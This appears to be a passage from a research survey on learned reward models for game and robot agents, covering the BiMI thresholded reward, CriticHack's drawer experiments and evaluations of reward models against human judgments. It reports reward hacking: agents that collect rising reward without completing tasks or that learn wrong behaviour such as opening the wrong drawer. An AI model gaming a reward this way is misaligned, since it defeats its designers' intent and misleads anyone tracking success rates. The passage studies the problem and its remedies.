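The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is called BiMI, for binary mutual information. It replaces the continuous similarity reward with a single payment when the score passes a threshold $\hat{q}$, and reduces that payment if the score passes the threshold often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat{q}] - p,\; 0\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The discount $p$ is the share of steps in the previous training round at which the score for this instruction passed the threshold. If "climb the ladder" passed in 5% of steps, the reward for a passing step is 0.95, but if it passed in 60%, the reward is only 0.40. The researchers calibrate the threshold on correct pairs, aiming for at least 90% of them to pass.

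| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, both rewards now beat plain PPO, which scored 24.9. In Montezuma, BiMI helped little alone but a lot when combined with curiosity, which had reached only 0.174 by itself. In Crafter, the discount hurt performance because the player has to eat and drink repeatedly. Every version still scored below PPO's 16.8 there.

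With BiMI, the frame reward overtook the trajectory reward in Montezuma and Minigrid. In these games, the method of converting scores into rewards mattered more than whether the network received one frame or several.

A threshold can filter out half-finished attempts if they score lower than complete ones, but it doesn't help distinguish the right order from the wrong one if the encoder scores them almost the same. Suppose the right order scores 0.93, the wrong order 0.92, and the threshold is 0.85. Both attempts then earn the same reward, which removes even the 0.01 difference between them. In BiMI, a score above the threshold also advances the walkthrough's pointer, so a single false positive can move it past an instruction the agent hasn't completed.

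*VLAW* (2026) applies the same caution to robots. It counts an attempt as successful only if a generative model gives the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold substantially reduced false positives in a check of 40 attempts.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, because they also trained agents. They used a generative model to judge from video whether a robot arm had fitted a nut onto a peg, and the model often output "success" as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. An agent trained on these outputs collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

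One solution is to rewrite the instruction. A second model proposes new wordings, and the program tests them on a few demonstrations cut off at every possible point, strongly favoring wordings that avoid false positives. When the task was to move a can, the best wording reduced false positives from 26.1% to zero, but the reward model also recognized fewer real successes, down from 100% to 68.8%. Agents still learned much better. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, they did about as well as with a correct reward.

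Gumbsch and colleagues also tested RoboCLIP, which produced no successes on four Meta-World tasks. The cut-off demonstrations teach the model to reject unfinished attempts. They include no attempts in the wrong order, so the rewritten instructions may not help the model reject those.

### When success and failure rise together

An agent's success rate can rise while it also learns the wrong behavior. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's success estimate as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the share of episodes in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's correct success signal, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6. On a real robot, wrong openings rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after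 training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the correct signal.

Robometer scored a success higher than a failure in 85% of comparisons, but in most of the failures the robot had achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

The explanation uses a standard formula. If training maximizes the reward but penalizes departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$, the best policy produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability

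$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, a type of behavior becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of attempts in which the maintenance robot from the beginning of this section follows the right order would rise from 1% to 19%, while the share in which it follows the wrong order would rise from 5% to 77%. A researcher who tracked only the success rate would see a great improvement and miss the larger increase in wrong-order attempts.

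The drawer experiments are about which object the agent chooses, not the order of its steps. But the formula uses only scores and frequencies, so the same thing should happen with wrong-order attempts that score well. Luo and colleagues use the formula in a check that requires no training. They run the initial policy, label its attempts, and see whether the wrong ones score higher on average than those they compete with. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions only after training. To check for order, a researcher needs examples of steps done in the wrong order, and might have to stage them if the initial policy never gets far enough to produce any.

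Their repair is harder to apply to errors in the order of steps. After each episode, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, renders the images again and scores those. This removes the reward for opening the wrong drawer. But a robot that services a machine before switching it off has touched only the objects it was supposed to, so the program has nothing to put back.

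### Spills and collisions

Some errors happen on the way to a good result. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared people's judgments of real robots with the scores of three reward models: ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine (a generative model fine-tuned to score progress). For pairs of attempts at the same task, they checked whether a model gave a higher total reward to the attempt that people preferred.

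The models agreed with people in 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot had to pick something up and put it down. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot pours nuts onto a plate and some land beside it, but the rewards from ReWiND and GVL keep rising. In another, the robot has to lift a lid without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models still give high rewards.

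Tian and colleagues didn't train an agent on these rewards. By the rule from the drawer experiments, training would make spilling more common if an attempt with a spill scored higher than the robot's average attempt. That seems likely early in training, when the robot often fails to grasp the cup.

Liang and colleagues cite both studies in their November 2026 survey and argue that the harder a policy optimizes a reward, the more accurate the reward has to be. No evaluator they tested on RRM-Bench-1K fully met this requirement. *No Free Checker* (2026) states that researchers have largely not explored how far a robot policy can optimize a learned score before the score stops tracking the task.

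Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures and tested this explanation by giving GVL examples of bad behavior. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on tool use. For pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10% only when the examples also included a score for every moment of the failed attempt, which showed when the reward should fall. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on a task with no recorded failures.
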